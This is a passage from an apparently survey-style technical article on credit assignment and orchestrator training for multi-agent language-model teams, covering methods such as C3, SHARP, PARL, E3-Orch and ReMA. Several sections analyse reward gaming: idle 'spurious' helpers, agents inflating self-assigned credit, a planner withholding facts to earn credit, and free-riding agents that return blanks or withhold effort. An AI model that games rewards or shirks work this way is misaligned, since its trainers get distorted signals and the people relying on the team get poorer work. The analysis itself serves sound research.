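MALT, which Motwani and colleagues published in late 2024, was an early method that scored an output by what followed it. It samples several continuations of each role's output, forming a tree, and scores each output by the average result of the branches below it. If a draft leads to three critiques, each critique leads to three revisions, and six of the nine revisions are correct, the draft scores 0.67. A critique whose three revisions are all correct scores 1. MALT uses these scores to train off-policy, meaning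 on outputs the current policy did not generate.

C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, makes a similar comparison with the current policy in every round of training. It returns to a recorded point in a run, samples several alternative messages there, and continues each one to the final result. In their main experiment, a reasoner wrote two plans per problem and an actor wrote four solutions from each plan. The advantage of an alternative j is its average result minus that of the other alternatives at the same point:

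Aⱼ = Qⱼ − mean of Qₖ over all k ≠ j

Suppose three of the four solutions from plan 1 are right, and one of the four from plan 2.

| Output | Own result | Average of the alternatives | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| plan 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| plan 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| right solution from plan 1 | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| wrong solution from plan 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| right solution from plan 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
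| wrong solution from plan 2 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

A success from the poor plan receives three times as much credit as a success from the good one. Unlike AT-GRPO, C3 follows every alternative to the end, so it needs no intermediate score. It need not take more compute than ordinary training. The tree of two plans and eight solutions contains ten messages, whereas eight separate runs would contain 16.

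Chen and colleagues tested the estimates by comparing C3's ranking of alternative messages with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations of each message. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.69 for C3 with four continuations, compared with 0.73 between two reference rankings. A critic network trained on the same runs, which predicts each message's value instead of running the alternatives, reached only 0.29, and four times as much data did not close the gap.

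In training, the benefit of C3 depended on how much text the agents could write. With a limit of 512 tokens per message and five training seeds, a Qwen3-4B team scored 82.8% on MATH500 with C3, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 69.3% with MAPPO, which trains a central critic. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 scored 89.5% and MAPPO 88.9%, but the untrained team already scored 88.5%. Much of C3's eight-point lead over MAGRPO under the short limit may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens.

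The untrained team averaged 63.0% over four benchmarks with the longer limit, MAPPO 64.2% and C3 65.3%, with one trained model per method. MAGRPO collapsed late in training and ended at 1.9% on MATH500. C3 used 120 million training tokens and MAPPO 192 million, so on this two-agent team finer credit assignment gave slightly better results with fewer tokens.

### SHARP: masking one worker at a time

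*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method named after the Shapley value. It trains one model both as a planner, which splits a question into subtasks, and as the workers that search the web or run code for it. Each agent's reward is

r = 0.9 × (team result) + 0.9 × (credit) + 0.1 × (validity of its tool calls)

SHARP then normalises each agent's rewards separately, much as Dr. MAS does.

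SHARP masks one worker's contribution, keeps the rest of the run, and takes the change in the final result as that worker's credit. Despite its name, it does not average over groups of agents as the Shapley value does. In the earlier example, it would give A 0.6 and B 0.4 instead of their Shapley values. The difference is larger when workers duplicate each other's work. If two workers both find the decisive fact, masking either one changes nothing and both get zero, whereas the Shapley value would split the success between them.

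The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. A subtask that leads a worker to ruin the answer therefore lowers this credit no more than a useless subtask does, although the planner still loses the team reward.

In one example from the paper, the question is what share of the world's Jews in 1931 belonged to the group that makes up most of modern Jewry. The planner correctly answered 92% when it had a worker's search result but guessed 85% when the result was masked, so the worker received a credit of 1. Another question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, but the paper lists this worker as harmful, presumably because the expected answer names a party. When credit is measured this way, mistakes in the answer key cause mistakes in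 the credit.

With Qwen3-8B, SHARP averaged 32.6% on four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, which gives the planner and workers the same reward. The paper's headline gain of 14% is a relative improvement over the average of several multi-agent baselines, one of them untrained. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without the credit term, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% with credit for the workers only, and 50.8% with both. The full gain of 3.8 percentage points is about eight of the 200 test questions.

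The masked runs raised the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, so a fair test would also give the baseline twice the training time. But the trained team used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Even after training, 13.0% of worker calls helped and 4.4% did harm. In the other 83% or so, masking the worker left the result unchanged, so most of the comparisons gave no information about the workers.

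### Maestro: credit within one output

Parts of a single output can also deserve different credit. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies a team in which three agents each propose several solutions and a central agent, the only one trained, writes a rationale and then selects one solution. Plain GRPO gives every part of the central agent's output the same credit, so a correct choice also reinforces any padding or weak argument before it.

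Their training objective, CLPO, treats the choice and its rationale separately. The tokens that state the choice and its answer receive an advantage based on whether the candidate was right. For the rationales, CLPO ranks all the candidates by reward and trains the model to assign a higher average probability per token to the rationales of higher-ranked candidates. Averaging over tokens prevents a rationale's length from determining its rank.

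| Llama-8B, accuracy in % | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AMC (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained team | 87.0 | 23.7 |
| GRPO | 88.7 | 26.3 |
| CLPO | 89.3 | 28.5 |
| CLPO without the ranking of rationales | 88.1 | 26.1 |

Without the ranking that compares rationales, CLPO did no better than GRPO, so directing the reward to the choice was not enough by itself. Maestro does not address how to divide credit among agents that learn together, because the three agents that propose solutions stay frozen.

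### Credit judged by language models

Asking a language model who helped is cheaper than running the team again. MAPPA, for example, rewards each action according to feedback from an AI model. Li and colleagues also tested SEPO, in which the thinker and the solver score themselves and each other. SEPO combines these scores into a weight for each agent, and the two weights add up to about 1. The bonus is the agent's weight minus its average weight over the other runs of that problem and this one. The agent's reward is then

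r = 1 + 0.2 × bonus if the answer is right

r = −1 − 0.2 × bonus if the answer is wrong

A high score thus increases both the credit for a success and the blame for a failure. Li and colleagues describe the correct answer as the dominant signal because the bonus is so small, but this holds only before GRPO or GSPO rescales the rewards. After rescaling, on problems the team always solves, the whole signal comes from the agents' opinions of each other. For example, if all four runs are right and the thinker's weights are 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, its rewards are 1.02, 0.98, 1.02 and 0.98. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1.

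The thinker could exploit this by claiming a large share when the answer looks correct and a small share when it looks doubtful. Li and colleagues themselves warn that such scores can be noisy or exploitable. In ten comparisons with a shared reward under GSPO, SEPO was better in four, worse in two and equal in four.

In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) argues that judges and critics are only proxies until researchers calibrate them against actual continuations or interventions. The critic that reached a correlation of 0.29 in the C3 experiments shows how poor such a proxy can be. However, that critic was a small trained network, and a strong language model might judge better.

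### Value mixing

Value mixing, from older multi-agent research, learns how to divide credit from the team's rewards. In QMIX, each agent has a function Qᵢ that estimates how good each of its actions is, and a mixing network combines these estimates into a prediction of the team's total reward. Training adjusts both until the prediction fits the rewards the team receives. The mixing weights cannot be negative, so a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the prediction for the team. If the network has learned Q(team) = 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂, for instance, the predicted team reward is highest when each agent chooses the action with its own highest estimate.

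*Agent Q-Mix* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide who communicates with whom. In each round, a small graph network picks one of six actions for every agent, such as working alone, querying one teammate or broadcasting to all. The reward is accuracy minus a penalty for the tokens used. Training updates this network and the mixing network, but not the language models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a team using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite scored 20.8%, compared with 19.2% for each of two standard agent frameworks.

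Applying value mixing to the messages themselves would be harder, because an agent can compare six actions but not every possible text. With non-negative weights, the method also cannot represent cases where an agent's better action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. For example, if two agents succeed only when one speaks and the other listens, whether one should speak depends on whether the other is listening. Li and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that the effect of a message depends heavily on its context.

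### Long chains and hidden state

C3's accuracy with two agents does not carry over to larger teams. For each of six workflows, Chen and colleagues took four alternative first messages and continued the workflow four times from each. They then split the continuations into two halves and measured whether the messages ranked similarly in both. In the table, signal is the variance in the messages' true values, and noise is the variance of an average over four continuations.

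| Workflow | Rank correlation between halves | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| four turns | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

In the 10-agent chain, the two halves agreed no better than chance. The signal is weak because the first agent's wording barely affects the answer after nine other agents have worked on it. Reducing the noise to the level of the signal would take about 65 continuations per alternative, or 260 for this one message. Ignoring such a message does little harm because its alternatives are almost equally good, so the runs are more useful for messages whose alternatives differ. Spreading a small number of runs evenly does not work either, since eight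 runs over five messages leave fewer than two alternatives to compare for each message.

These demands may explain why so few methods assign credit to individual messages. In the separate survey of agent teams, Zhang found only one method, C3, that estimates counterfactual credit at this level.

Testing alternatives to a message also requires restoring everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' mathematics teams meet this condition because the agents read only recorded text, but a team that edits files or uses live websites may not. Zhang proves that in such cases a text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose a server crashes in half of all runs, an agent restarts it in exactly those runs, and every run succeeds, but the log does not record the crashes. If the restart was essential after a crash and would have been harmless otherwise,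 always restarting gives a success rate 0.5 higher than never restarting. If the server would have recovered by itself and restarting a healthy one would have ruined the run, the difference is −0.5. Both possibilities produce the same logs, so collecting more of them cannot show which is true.

Even a correctly measured difference can give an agent the wrong incentive. In SHARP, the planner earns credit when the team fails without a worker's report, so both planner and worker can earn credit if the planner leaves a fact it remembers out of its notes and asks the worker to look it up. If the planner writes the fact down first, the team may still reach the same right answer with the report masked, and neither agent earns credit for the search. Developers could check for this by measuring, before and after training, how often the planner still answers correctly when every worker's report is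 masked.

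## Training the agent that hands out the work

The planner in SHARP decides what its workers get to do, so its choices also determine which of them can earn credit. An agent that splits a task, hands the parts to other agents and combines their results is an orchestrator. Suppose a user asks one for the founding year and head office of 40 companies. It has four kinds of decision to make:

- whether to create helpers at all, or look the companies up itself
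- what to give each helper, including how many companies, which tools and, if there is a choice, which model
- how to combine the results, for example when two helpers report different years
- when to stop, rather than send a helper back for missing entries

Zhang divides the work slightly differently, into five decisions, and found no method up to May 2026 that explicitly trained the decision to stop. The verifier in Dr. MAS comes close, since it decides whether its team needs more evidence.

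A team can also work without an orchestrator. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), three separately fine-tuned agents read the same conversation and bid for control of it. One can search, another can open pages, and the third can find text in them. Any of the three may give the final answer.

### Frozen workers or trained workers

Developers can train the orchestrator alone and freeze the workers, or train them all together. Freezing the workers removes the non-stationarity of joint training. It also simplifies credit assignment, because only the orchestrator's decisions need credit. Frozen workers can be commercial models whose weights the developers cannot change. But they never learn to follow this orchestrator's instructions better, so the orchestrator has to work around their weaknesses.

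Joint training lets both the orchestrator and its helpers adapt, but it brings back the problems described in the earlier sections. It also has to handle a varying number of helpers, since an orchestrator may start two in one run and five in the next. M-GRPO trains a main agent and its sub-agents together, using what Zhang describes as a hierarchical version of GRPO. WideSeek-R1, also in Zhang's collection, is a method for search teams that scale in width, adding agents that search in parallel instead of giving one agent more steps. Joint training does not guarantee a better team, as Zeng and colleagues found with their Orch-Workers teams.

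### Kimi K2.5 and its frozen helpers

Moonshot kept the workers frozen when training Kimi K2.5, citing problems with credit assignment and unstable training in its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). In its method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL), the workers run on fixed earlier checkpoints of the model, and the orchestrator treats their reports like any other tool output. To save computation, Moonshot trained the orchestrator with small worker models first and moved to larger ones later.

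The orchestrator creates the helpers' roles during the run, such as physics researcher or fact checker, so the helpers are specialised by prompt and not by weights.

An orchestrator trained only on final results may never learn to delegate. Early in training its instructions are poor and its helpers contribute little, so working alone earns more, and each update makes delegation rarer. Moonshot calls this serial collapse. PARL counters it by adding two terms to the reward:

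r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(perf)

The first term rewards the agent for starting helpers, the second rewards it for the share of assigned subtasks that the helpers finish, and the third scores the final result. Moonshot reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end only the third term counts.

The tasks also encourage delegation, because many need either a wide search of independent sources or several deep lines of reasoning, which a single agent can hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts contain no instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

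### Helpers with nothing to do

An orchestrator rewarded for parallel work can exploit the reward by starting many helpers without meaningfully dividing the task. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism, and the second reward term is meant to prevent it. The next table applies the reward to the 40 companies, using invented numbers. The parallel term is the number of helpers divided by ten, and the result is the share of correct entries.

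| What the orchestrator does | Parallel | Finish | Result | Total with λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0 | Total with both at 0.5 | Total with both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| starts ten helpers with no workable task | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| gives four helpers ten companies each | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| starts ten helpers and asks each to repeat the question | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

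Without the finish term, ten idle helpers score higher than a sensible division of the work. Adding the term reverses this, but only when the helpers cannot finish their subtasks. Trivial subtasks are easy to finish, so the last row still scores highest while both weights are at 0.5. Reducing the weights to zero removes this incentive.

Reducing a reward term's weight works better with Moonshot's update than it would with plain GRPO. Moonshot subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the term's influence shrinks along with its weight. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation could restore even a tiny bonus for parallel work to full strength, as it does with SEPO's small bonuses.

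Moonshot also limits runs by their critical steps, a measure of how long the team takes when helpers work at the same time:

CriticalSteps = Σₜ ( S(main)ₜ + maxᵢ S(helper i)ₜ )

The number of critical steps in each stage t is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest helper. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three helpers, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage then takes 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work into 17, 17 and 18, the stage takes only 19. The limit thus favours balanced subtasks. Adding five helpers that stop after one step would leave the count at 19, so this measure neither rewards nor penalises useless helpers. Once λ₁ and λ₂ have reached zero, PARL's reward no longer favours such helpers, but it has no term that penalises them.

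### What the swarm gained

*Kimi K2.5* compares the trained swarm with the same model working alone.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that discards old context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

On BrowseComp, the 17.8-point gain from using helpers shrinks to 3.5 points when the single agent can clear its history once its context window is full. Helpers solve the same problem because each keeps its own history and sends back only what matters. The gain on Moonshot's own benchmark is nearly as large as the original 17.8 points, but Moonshot designed the tasks to reward parallel work.

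The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch faster than the single agent. It needed about a third of the single agent's time for the lowest target score, falling to less than a quarter for the highest. This doesn't mean it used less computation. According to Kimi, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each helper up to 100, so a swarm may do far more work in total than the number of critical steps indicates.

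These comparisons test the whole system. To measure what PARL contributed, Moonshot would have to compare K2.5 with a version that can create helpers but has not had the orchestrator training. The training curves are some evidence that the orchestrator learned, since accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together. But the reward and the tasks both favoured parallel work, so the two would probably rise together even if some of the helpers were unnecessary.

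*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test by an outside group, gives reason for doubt. Ten models acted as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with the same pool of helper models. The orchestrators could not use tools themselves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most helpers at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. Averaged over the tasks, K2.5 scored 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4 and about 40 for three other open models. On wide search, a kind of task that PARL trains for, K2.5 scored 12.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 30.4.

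K2.5 did better at tasks that depend on choosing and briefing helpers. In a treasure hunt where helpers with two roles explore a map, only GPT-5.4 beat it. The benchmark differs from Moonshot's training in its tools, its helpers and its ban on the orchestrator acting alone, any of which could have lowered K2.5's scores. Still, whatever K2.5 learned about running many helpers did not reliably carry over to a new setting.

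Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well the orchestrators divided tasks, delegated them and combined the results. Combining the results was consistently the weakest of the three, and none of PARL's extra reward terms addresses it directly.

Later Kimi models allow larger swarms, but the benefit of using a swarm is harder to judge. Zhang reports that K2.6 raised the maximum number of helpers from 100 to 300 and the maximum number of coordinated steps from 1,500 to 4,000. Kimi (2026) announced K3 in July and described a gravitational-wave analysis that used more than 20 helpers at once, but did not mention PARL. With a context window of a million tokens and no context management, K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp, well above K2.5's swarm. K3 is a much stronger model in general, so this comparison doesn't test whether swarms help, though the longer window does weaken one of the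 reasons for using them.

### E3-Orch: paying for every helper

PARL's final reward does not penalise waste. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) also trains only the orchestrator, but rewards it for performance, low cost and completeness. In each round, the orchestrator sets a milestone, an intermediate goal that it can check. It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks, lists their dependencies and assigns each subtask to a worker. Independent subtasks run at the same time. After reading the results, the orchestrator sets another milestone or gives the final answer.

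For training, E3-Orch branches from recorded milestones and plans, much as C3 branches from messages. It then scores each decision in three ways.

The performance reward uses the n continuations that follow a decision, of which k succeed. It is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in n attempts, starting from the assumption that all rates are equally likely:

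R(perf) = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1)

B is the beta function. With four continuations, the reward is 0.50 for no successes, 0.78 for one, 0.92 for two, 0.98 for three and 0.996 for four. One success in a single attempt gets 0.83, which is less than four out of four because it is weaker evidence, but also less than two out of four. The reward measures confidence that a decision can work at all, and it is almost the same for a fairly good decision as for an excellent one.

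The cost reward compares a decision with its alternatives from the same point in the run. If the runs that follow two plans use 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, the average is 8,000 and the standard deviation 2,000, so the plans receive +1 and −1. The plan with the lower token count receives +1 even if it fails. The completeness reward is 1 if a milestone or plan is correctly formatted and can be carried out, and 0 otherwise. A plan scores 0 if it names a worker that does not exist or has two subtasks that wait for each other, but the reward does not measure whether a subtask is worth doing. E3-Orch computes a separate advantage from each reward, then adds the advantages with fixed weights.

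E3-Orch, with Qwen2.5-7B as the orchestrator, beat the best competing method on every benchmark, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. The next table shows average scores with Qwen2.5-7B workers. The best earlier methods, AgentFlow and MAS-Orchestra, also train an orchestrator.

| | Mathematics | Household and shopping tasks | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3-Orch | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| with ordinary separate runs instead of branching | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
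| with the plain success rate as performance reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| without the cost reward | 50.6 | 65.1 | 13.5 |
| best earlier method | 49.6 | 63.9 | 11.4 |

E3-Orch falls behind the best earlier method in all three groups when it trains on ordinary runs. Organising the work into milestones is therefore not enough to give it the lead, which also depends on the more precise credit assignment. The performance reward does better than the plain success rate even though it reduces the differences between good decisions, perhaps because most decisions in these tasks have few successes to compare.

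Without the cost reward, scores fell only slightly, but the workers wrote between 24% and 82% more tokens. A comparison of accuracy alone would therefore miss most of this waste. The trained orchestrator also learned when to use the stronger, more expensive of its two workers. During training, the share of calls it sent to the cheaper, weaker worker rose from 59% to 75% on MATH500 but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The reported efficiency leaves out the tokens that the orchestrator writes, so the saving for the whole team is uncertain.

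The orchestrator reads a short profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools, so the workers can be changed after training. Liu, Luo and colleagues trained E3-Orch with Qwen2.5-7B workers and then substituted GPT-5-mini. E3-Orch kept its lead, scoring 45.7% on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, against 43.1% for MAS-Orchestra. Adding a third worker also improved E3-Orch's scores, while MasRouter, a method that learns to choose among models, lost several points.

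### A planner that never sees the workers

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, go further and hide the workers' identities from the planner. Their system, DEORCH, separates planning from the choice of worker:

1. The planner divides the task into subtasks without any information about the workers.
2. A separate matcher describes how well the available workers suit each subtask, using six numbers that do not identify anyone.
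3. The planner decides how to handle each subtask, for example with one worker, a debate or a review, and how many workers it needs.
4. The matcher picks the workers.

The matcher needs no retraining when a new worker is added. Each worker attempts a fixed set of test problems once, and the matcher estimates the worker's chance of success on a subtask from its results on similar problems. If three test problems are relevant, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a worker that solved the first and third has an estimated chance of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7.

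During training, the method samples several ways to divide a task and several ways to handle each division. A division's advantage is its average result minus the average over all divisions. The method compares ways of handling a division only with others for the same division, using the reward Q × exp(−βc), where Q is the quality of the result, c is the number of worker calls and β sets the penalty for calls. If β is 0.05, two successful plans (Q = 1) for the same division with two and six calls receive rewards of 0.90 and 0.74, so the plan with two calls gets the positive advantage. A failed plan receives zero however few calls it makes, which avoids the loophole in E3-Orch's cost reward.

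Wu and Lu trained a Qwen3-8B planner with six workers, then tested it with four workers it had never used. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| | Original workers | Calls per task | Unseen workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single worker | 39.2 | 1.00 | 40.8 |
| All workers answer independently | 46.0 | 7.00 | 47.5 |
| Untrained planner | 38.3 | 4.92 | – |
| Conductor | 44.0 | 6.16 | 40.9 |
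| MAS-Orchestra | 49.1 | 5.63 | – |
| DEORCH | 51.5 | 5.35 | 50.2 |

The planner still helped with unseen workers, but its lead over simply asking all of them fell from 5.5 points to 2.7. Conductor, which learns to assign subtasks to particular workers, lost nearly all its advantage over the best single worker. This supports separating planning from the choice of workers, although Conductor is a weaker baseline than MAS-Orchestra, which did better with the original workers. MAS-Orchestra also doesn't choose among workers, but it was not included in the test with unseen workers.

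Unlike Moonshot's experiment, this one also tested the planner without training. The untrained planner scored 38.3, less than the best worker alone. Training added 13.2 points, mostly by teaching the planner how to divide tasks. When Wu and Lu kept the trained planner's divisions but gave every subtask to one worker, the score was still 50.4, with only 1.68 calls per task, so the planner must have left many tasks whole or split them just once. The debates, reviews and extra workers added about one point and more than tripled the number of calls.

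### What companies disclose about training for teamwork

Moonshot is the only large developer in Zhang's survey that has published a method for training an orchestrator. OpenAI describes its Codex app as a command centre for software agents that work in parallel. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users create sub-agents, and the company has written about 16 copies of Claude that built a C compiler together. According to Zhang, neither company discloses in its material whether it used reinforcement learning to train agents to coordinate.

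The products show that these models can work in teams, but not whether they were trained with other agents. A model trained only on long solo tasks may learn to write clear instructions and check results, skills that are also useful for directing helpers. The developers could instead have written the coordination into the surrounding software. GPT-5.4 scored highest as an orchestrator on SwarmBench and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time, but neither result shows whether OpenAI or Google trained its model with other agents. Zhang's comparison of company systems does not include Google.

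## Agents that leave the work to others

In a team with fixed roles, an agent with useful work to do may leave it to a teammate. This is called free riding, and papers also call such an agent lazy. The agent contributes little and still receives the team reward, although the team would do better if it contributed. Free riding differs from the case where an orchestrator starts helpers that have nothing useful to do.

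The last condition separates free riding from a sensible division of labour. In the calendar team, a tester that finds no problems in a correct program adds almost nothing, but it is not free riding, because there was nothing to find. A tester is free riding if it reports no problems because it ran no tests, and the program then fails when one booking ends as the next begins. Both testers write the same message, so their output alone does not distinguish them.

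### Why an agent might hold back

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applies a condition from the economist Bengt Holmström's model of teams. Let ΔY be the team's gain from an agent's effort, c the cost of that effort to the agent, and α the share of the gain that the agent receives. The agent has a reason to free ride if

ΔY > c but αΔY < c

Suppose careful testing raises the calendar team's expected reward by 0.3, but a penalty on long outputs lowers the tester's reward by 0.15. A tester that receives the whole team reward gains a net 0.15 by testing. If the three agents split the team reward equally, the tester's share of the gain is 0.1, so it loses a net 0.05 by testing.

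Malenfant tested free riding with a game in which an agent could either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or look up a hidden danger in its partner's task. In one version, looking up the danger carried a penalty of 0.10 and gave the pair a benefit of 1.0. The agent gave up 0.45 by helping, so it gained only if it received more than 45% of the benefit. Across nine lookup penalties, GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the break-even point and always helped when it was just above. Claude Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping lowered its own reward, although it understood the payoffs. The models differed in this way without any training in the game.

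Most of the training methods in the earlier sections give every agent the full team reward and do not penalise effort. Holmström's condition cannot hold under these methods, because anything that raises the team's reward also raises the agent's. Free riding must therefore come from the training process, for example from noisy credit assignment or from an update that weights runs unevenly. It can also sustain itself, because once one agent does all the work, its partner's contributions make little difference to the result and training has little to reinforce.

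Penalties for invalid formatting can discourage an agent from contributing. In *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a planner could split a problem into parts, rewrite it, or add nothing. A planner with 1 billion parameters soon added nothing to any problem, which avoided the formatting penalty. One with 8 billion learned to adapt its help to the difficulty of the problem. Adding nothing to easy problems is a sensible division of labour. The smaller planner was free riding only if its plans would have helped, and a model that small may not have been able to produce useful ones.

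Whether an idle agent harms the team also depends on the conditions. After Malenfant applied a method that rewrites prompts based on the team's scores, the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1 agents rose from 22.2% to 100%, while their lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The most attractive option was always the dangerous one, so the agents could avoid it without a lookup. Success fell to 12.5% when this pattern was removed and to zero when it was reversed. A test for free riding therefore has to match the conditions in which the team will work.

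### ReMA's planner and reasoner

ReMA divides mathematical reasoning between two agents. The planner, which Wan and colleagues call the meta-thinking agent, decides how to approach the problem and monitors progress. The reasoner carries out the steps and gives the final answer.

In the single-turn version, the planner writes one plan and the reasoner writes one solution. The agents have separate weights and take turns being trained. The planner's reward is the average correctness of the reasoner's solutions, with a penalty if the planner writes the final answer itself. In the multi-turn version, the agents share one set of weights and alternate until the planner declares the work finished. If the answer is then correct, the team earns a reward of 1. Wan and colleagues mention no penalty in this version for a planner that solves the whole problem.

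They also found that some multi-turn settings collapsed into empty responses after a few turns. Zhang, Li and colleagues reported in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (November 2025) that the trained reasoner often returned blanks or just copied or summarised the planner's messages.

In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner returned a blank, the planner declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct number is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. The reasoner was free riding, because it could have caught the mistake by counting the letters.

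### Measuring influence by hiding a step

To estimate how much each agent contributed, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one step and measured the KL divergence between its predictions for the next step with and without that block. A small divergence means the blocked step had little influence on the next one.

In the untrained team, both agents had substantial influence. After ReMA training, the reasoner had much less influence than the planner. During a longer training run, the reasoner's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

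The next table gives the scores on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B. Dr. MAMR, short for Multi-Agent Meta-Reasoning Done Right, is Zhang and colleagues' remedy.

| Team | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| ReMA with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Dr. MAMR | 78.4% |

The drop after ReMA training is three problems out of 500, and the gain from the prompt is six. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The prompt also told the planner to leave the final calculation to the reasoner, so it did more than discourage blanks.

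The first two scores may not come from multi-turn teams. Wan and colleagues report the same 75.0% and 74.4% for their single-turn experiment, and the 75.0% is the score of one untrained model working alone. If Zhang and colleagues reused these results, the drop cannot support an explanation based on the number of turns. The fall in the reasoner's influence during training is better evidence of free riding.

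Low influence does not prove free riding either. When a reasoner checks a step and finds it correct, the check may change little, but the same check would matter if the step were wrong. The measure also counts changes that make the next step worse.

### Does dividing by the number of turns cause it?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training objective, which averages over the turns of each run:

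J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ Jᵢₜ

G is the number of runs in the group, Tᵢ is the number of turns in run i, and Jᵢₜ is the contribution of turn t. Each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn run and 1/6 in a six-turn run. If both runs succeed with the same advantage, the update reinforces each turn of the short run three times as strongly. In the first 20 training steps, runs with blanks or copies had fewer turns than other runs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that dividing by Tᵢ favours lazy behaviour.

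Their theorem compares a short run S with a long run L that start from the same point and earn the same reward. If Z is the gradient from one turn before the division and g is the gradient after it, then

‖g(S)‖ / ‖g(L)‖ = (T(L) / T(S)) × (‖Z(S)‖ / ‖Z(L)‖)

If one run has two turns and another has six, dividing each gradient by the number of turns leaves the shorter run with the larger gradient, unless the longer run's gradient was at least three times as large before the division.

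When both advantages are negative, Zhang and colleagues' inequality implies that the update penalises the shorter run more, because a larger gradient with a negative advantage is a larger penalty. They claim instead that the update penalises the shorter run less, so the bias also favours short runs in this case. This table shows the larger penalty for a group in which half the runs succeed.

| Run | Advantage | Weight of each turn | Effect on each turn |
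|---|---|---|---|
| two turns, succeeds | +1 | 1/2 | +0.50 |
| six turns, succeeds | +1 | 1/6 | +0.17 |
| two turns, fails | −1 | 1/2 | −0.50 |
| six turns, fails | −1 | 1/6 | −0.17 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes the same pattern in GRPO's division by the number of tokens, which favours short correct answers but penalises long incorrect answers less than short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) and *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) also conclude that this division makes training on failures encourage longer outputs.

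Counting the failed runs also weakens the explanation as a whole. If short and long runs each succeed half the time, the effects of success and failure cancel for both, and on average the update favours neither. If instead one of four short runs succeeds and three of four long ones do, the effects on a turn add up to −1 for the short runs and +0.33 for the long ones, so the update moves the team away from the short route. The unequal weights change how fast the team learns here, but they do not make the update favour the less successful route.

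The division can still favour laziness if a run's length depends on its outcome. For example, if runs with an active reasoner take six turns to succeed but only two to fail, each success adds 0.17 and each failure subtracts 0.50. The update then discourages active reasoning even if active runs succeed as often as lazy ones. ReMA could produce such cases because it ends a run with a reward of zero when a response is too long, and a blank response is never too long. Comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs, with and without blanks, would test this explanation.

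### What Dr. MAMR changes

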